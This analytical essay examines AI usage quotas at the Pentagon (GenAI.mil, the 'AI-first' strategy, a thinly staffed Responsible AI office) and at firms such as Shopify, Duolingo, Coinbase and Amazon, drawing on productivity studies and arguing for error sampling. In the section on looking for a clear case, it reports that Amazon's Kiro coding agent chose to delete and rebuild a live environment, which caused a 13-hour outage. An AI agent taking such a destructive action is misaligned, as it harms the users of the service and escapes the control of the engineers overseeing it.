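### Funding by usage at the Pentagon

The Pentagon went further in January 2026, with a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026) told its chief digital and AI officer to develop measures of "AI system usage and mission impact", and to decide "principally" on that basis which AI projects to fund and which to end. It also called for managing adoption rates as "decisive variables", and for monthly reports on how fast its main projects deploy their systems.

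This strategy doesn't require a set share of staff to use AI by a given date. But a tool with few users may lose its budget, which gives its manager a stronger incentive than any Congress attached to the one-third goal. Commanders also have a reason to use AI, since exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" it face a budget review.

Pairing usage with mission impact is sensible if the Pentagon can measure both. It can count usage from the first day, but to measure impact it has to compare units that have the tool with similar units that don't, or at least record how the work went before the tool was introduced. The same strategy makes a comparison between units less likely, because every component is supposed to adopt AI at once.

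The department also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and plans to make this a main criterion when it buys models. A unit could test a model on one kind of task in that time, since showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 correct answers in a row, or about ten a day. But the Pentagon had 378 recorded uses of AI in February 2026. Testing each of them this way would take about 113,000 checked answers, and more whenever a new model arrived. Not all 378 uses depend on commercial models, and many need much less than 99 percent reliability. A new model may also be more reliable than the one it replaces, in which case waiting keeps the less reliable model in use.

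The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It can't cancel the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons, but it may waive much of the checking of office software, which only policy requires. The strategy's stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't specify whether "alignment" means AI that behaves as intended or agreement among offices.

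Practice may be more cautious than the rhetoric. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI expected its chatbot to join the Pentagon's AI service in early July. It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Whatever caused the delay, the Pentagon completed those tests. But they cover only security, and a secure chatbot can still get facts wrong.

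### Counting GenAI.mil's users

GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, is a portal through which the Pentagon's three million soldiers, civilians and contractors can use commercial AI models. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) reports from a conference that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI at the start of 2025, and that 1.7 million had used the portal by September 2026. About half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

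Officials can report that 57 percent of personnel have tried the portal or that 17 percent use AI nearly every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly number of users higher than the number who had supposedly ever used the portal. One figure may have been out of date, or officials may have counted accounts for one and people for the other. Basing budgets on usage would require an agreed definition of a user.

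Staff had also used the portal to create 100,000 agents by the spring. That total is a sign of strong interest, but it doesn't measure how many of the agents work or are still in use.

The department doesn't always want more use, either. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that AI was "getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there wasn't enough computing capacity. He wants people to choose models of the right size for each job, but an office whose budget depends on its usage figures has no reason to use less.

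Pentagon officials have encouraged the use of AI to draft reports to Congress. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Errors in these reports could matter because Congress relies on them to supervise the Pentagon. Drafting a report with AI is reasonable if an expert checks every figure, but a busy office might spend the time saved on the next request rather than on checking.

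### The people who are supposed to check

The Pentagon has had a Responsible AI program since 2021. The division that runs it is meant to speed up adoption by using testing and monitoring to give people good reasons to trust AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes the program as short of staff and coordination. Both that report and Oliverio's (2026) *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* state that the division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026.

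Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that, according to the audit, the council coordinating the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. The audit also found that by April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, though officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

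GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Without that monitoring, those three offices would have no dependable way to tell if a tool became less accurate. GAO acknowledges that the 10 projects can't represent all 378.

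The council's lapse began more than a year before the January strategy, so the strategy can't have caused it. As with the weapons testers, the Pentagon increased the pressure to adopt when its capacity for checking was already low.

### Companies that grade staff on AI use

Some companies judge individual employees on their use of AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, published a memo that made "reflexive" use of AI a basic expectation and added questions about it to performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. Congress shifted the burden of proof in a similar way when it told the Pentagon to prefer uncrewed systems. Both rules are weak because supporters of the technology can always argue that the next version will do the job.

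Later that month Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that AI use would count in performance reviews and that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could handle. He wrote that he would accept occasional small losses of quality to move quickly. Like Congress, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase set a share and a date. In September 2025 he said that he wanted AI to generate more than half of the company's code by October, up from about 40 percent, and that people had to review and understand the code.

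The choice of measure affects what staff will do:

| What the employer counts | How staff can raise it without more useful work |
|---|---|
| Weekly log-ins | Open the tool and ask it something trivial |
| Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes | Have an agent reread a large set of files for every small question |
| Share of code that AI wrote | Accept long-winded code, or let AI write what nobody needs |
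| Results achieved with AI | Credit AI with results that would have happened anyway |

Most evidence that employees use tokens for show comes from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard ranking colleagues by token use, and that some staff had left agents running for hours to climb it. The leaderboard soon disappeared. Meta's official reviews use a better measure, the results employees achieve with AI. In a 2025 survey by Howdy, a recruiting firm, 16 percent of American professionals admitted that they sometimes pretend to use AI at work. The firm ran the survey partly for publicity, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

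### Whether the pressure produces useful work

I know of no experiment that randomly assigned some employees a usage quota and compared their work with that of colleagues without one. The best studies measure the effects of giving people access to AI or encouraging them to use it.

Access to AI tools often helps people get more work done. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined three experiments, covering nearly 4,900 programmers, in which companies gave a randomly chosen group an AI coding assistant. Those who used it completed about 26 percent more tasks. However, they were free to ignore it, and people who use such a tool only because of a quota may not gain as much.

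Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI by choice and save four hours a week each. A quota then makes the other 40 use it too. If half of them save an hour a week and half lose one, usage rises from 60 to 100 percent but the company saves no additional time. If the 40 hadn't been using AI only because they had never tried it, the quota could save a lot of time.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official pay records. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83 percent of workers used them, compared with 47 percent elsewhere. Users saved only about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Encouragement therefore raised use much more than output. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so the savings are probably larger now.

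People are also poor judges of whether a tool helps them. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, the data suggested that AI did speed programmers up, though with a wide margin of error. An employer who asks staff whether AI saves them time may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

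Reliance on unchecked output is better documented. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants tasks to do with or without GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks that suited it. On a problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84 percent of consultants without it found the right answer, compared with 70 percent of those with it and 60 percent of those who also had a short course in using it. A little training seems to have increased automation bias, as in the aircraft identification experiment.

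Colleagues often have to deal with unchecked AI output. BetterUp Labs and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,150 American office workers in 2025, and 40 percent had received polished but useless AI-generated work in the previous month. The recipients estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. Usage figures would still count the sender as a productive user of AI. The researchers partly blamed bosses who demand AI everywhere, but they didn't compare companies with and without such demands.

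### Looking for a clear case

A case would confirm the suspicion about usage targets only if the tool was unreliable, people depended on it without an adequate fallback, and there was evidence that a target led them to do so. I have not found a case that meets all three conditions.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption to one service in December 2025, after engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon had a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, and managers tracked it.

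Amazon called the interruption a user error. The engineer had broader permissions than intended, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It then required a second person to approve that kind of access. The target also doesn't explain the engineers' decision, because a developer could meet it by using AI to write code without letting an agent act on a live system. The engineers still knew how to do the job themselves, so they had misplaced their trust once but had not become dependent on the agent.

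Duolingo did plan to give up a fallback, the contractors who used to do the work. But von Ahn chose that as a business strategy, and it would have gone ahead without the questions in performance reviews. The strategy also helped the company release 148 new courses in about a year in 2025, whereas its first 100 had taken about 12 years.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied on AI too early by its chief executive's account. It cut back on human customer service, then began recruiting people again in 2025 after he concluded that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna was trying to save money, and a usage quota doesn't seem to have played a part.

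The lack of reported cases of harm is weak evidence that quotas are safe. Most quotas are less than two years old, companies don't publish their internal errors, and employees who used AI only to look busy have little reason to admit it.

### Learning by using

Managers reasonably reply that people have to use a tool to learn it. Lütke wrote that many people give up when their first attempt fails, and that his earlier invitation to experiment had been too easy to ignore. He is probably right about some of them, because algorithm aversion is common.

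A study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond supports him. They followed more than 5,000 customer service agents as a company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had learned something from its suggestions. The opposite seems to have happened to the Polish doctors.

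The customer service agents could see within minutes whether a suggestion had solved the caller's problem. Someone who uses AI to draft a legal summary may not learn for months that it left out a clause. A usage target gives both practice, but only the customer service agents get the feedback to learn when to distrust the tool.

The managers' argument also supports a temporary target better than a permanent one. A company could ask everyone to use AI on real work for three months and then stop tracking usage. People who still avoid it by then probably have a reason, and their managers could learn something by asking what it is.

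### Counting errors too

In 1983 Andrew Grove, then president of Intel, advised managers to pair each measure of quantity with a measure of quality. If a company counts the invoices its clerks process, it should also count the mistakes auditors and suppliers find.

Software teams already measure stability alongside speed. DORA, a research group at Google, recommends tracking how often a team releases changes and how often those changes cause failures. In its 2024 survey, teams that used more AI had slightly slower and clearly less stable releases. In its 2025 survey, teams that used more AI were faster but still less stable. These are correlations, but a company that measured only AI use, or only speed, wouldn't have noticed the lower stability.

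Office work rarely produces such a natural count of failures, so somebody has to check samples. Suppose an office of 100 people checks five AI-assisted documents from each person every month, and 4 percent of all documents contain a serious error. The office will find about 20 errors in its 500 documents. If the error rate doubles, it will find about 40, too large a rise to blame on chance. But an employee with double the usual error rate would still have no serious errors in their five documents about two months in three.

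The sample is large enough to judge the tool and the office, but too small to rank individuals. Log-ins and token counts are exact for every employee. A manager who puts both error rates and usage into individual reviews will end up rewarding usage, because that is where employees visibly differ. It would be better to leave usage out of individual reviews and use the office's error rate to decide which tasks people may give to the AI next.

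The checkers should answer to someone other than the manager who promised the adoption figures. They should also record how often staff correct the AI's work. If corrections fall while the sampled error rate stays the same, staff have probably stopped reviewing the work carefully.
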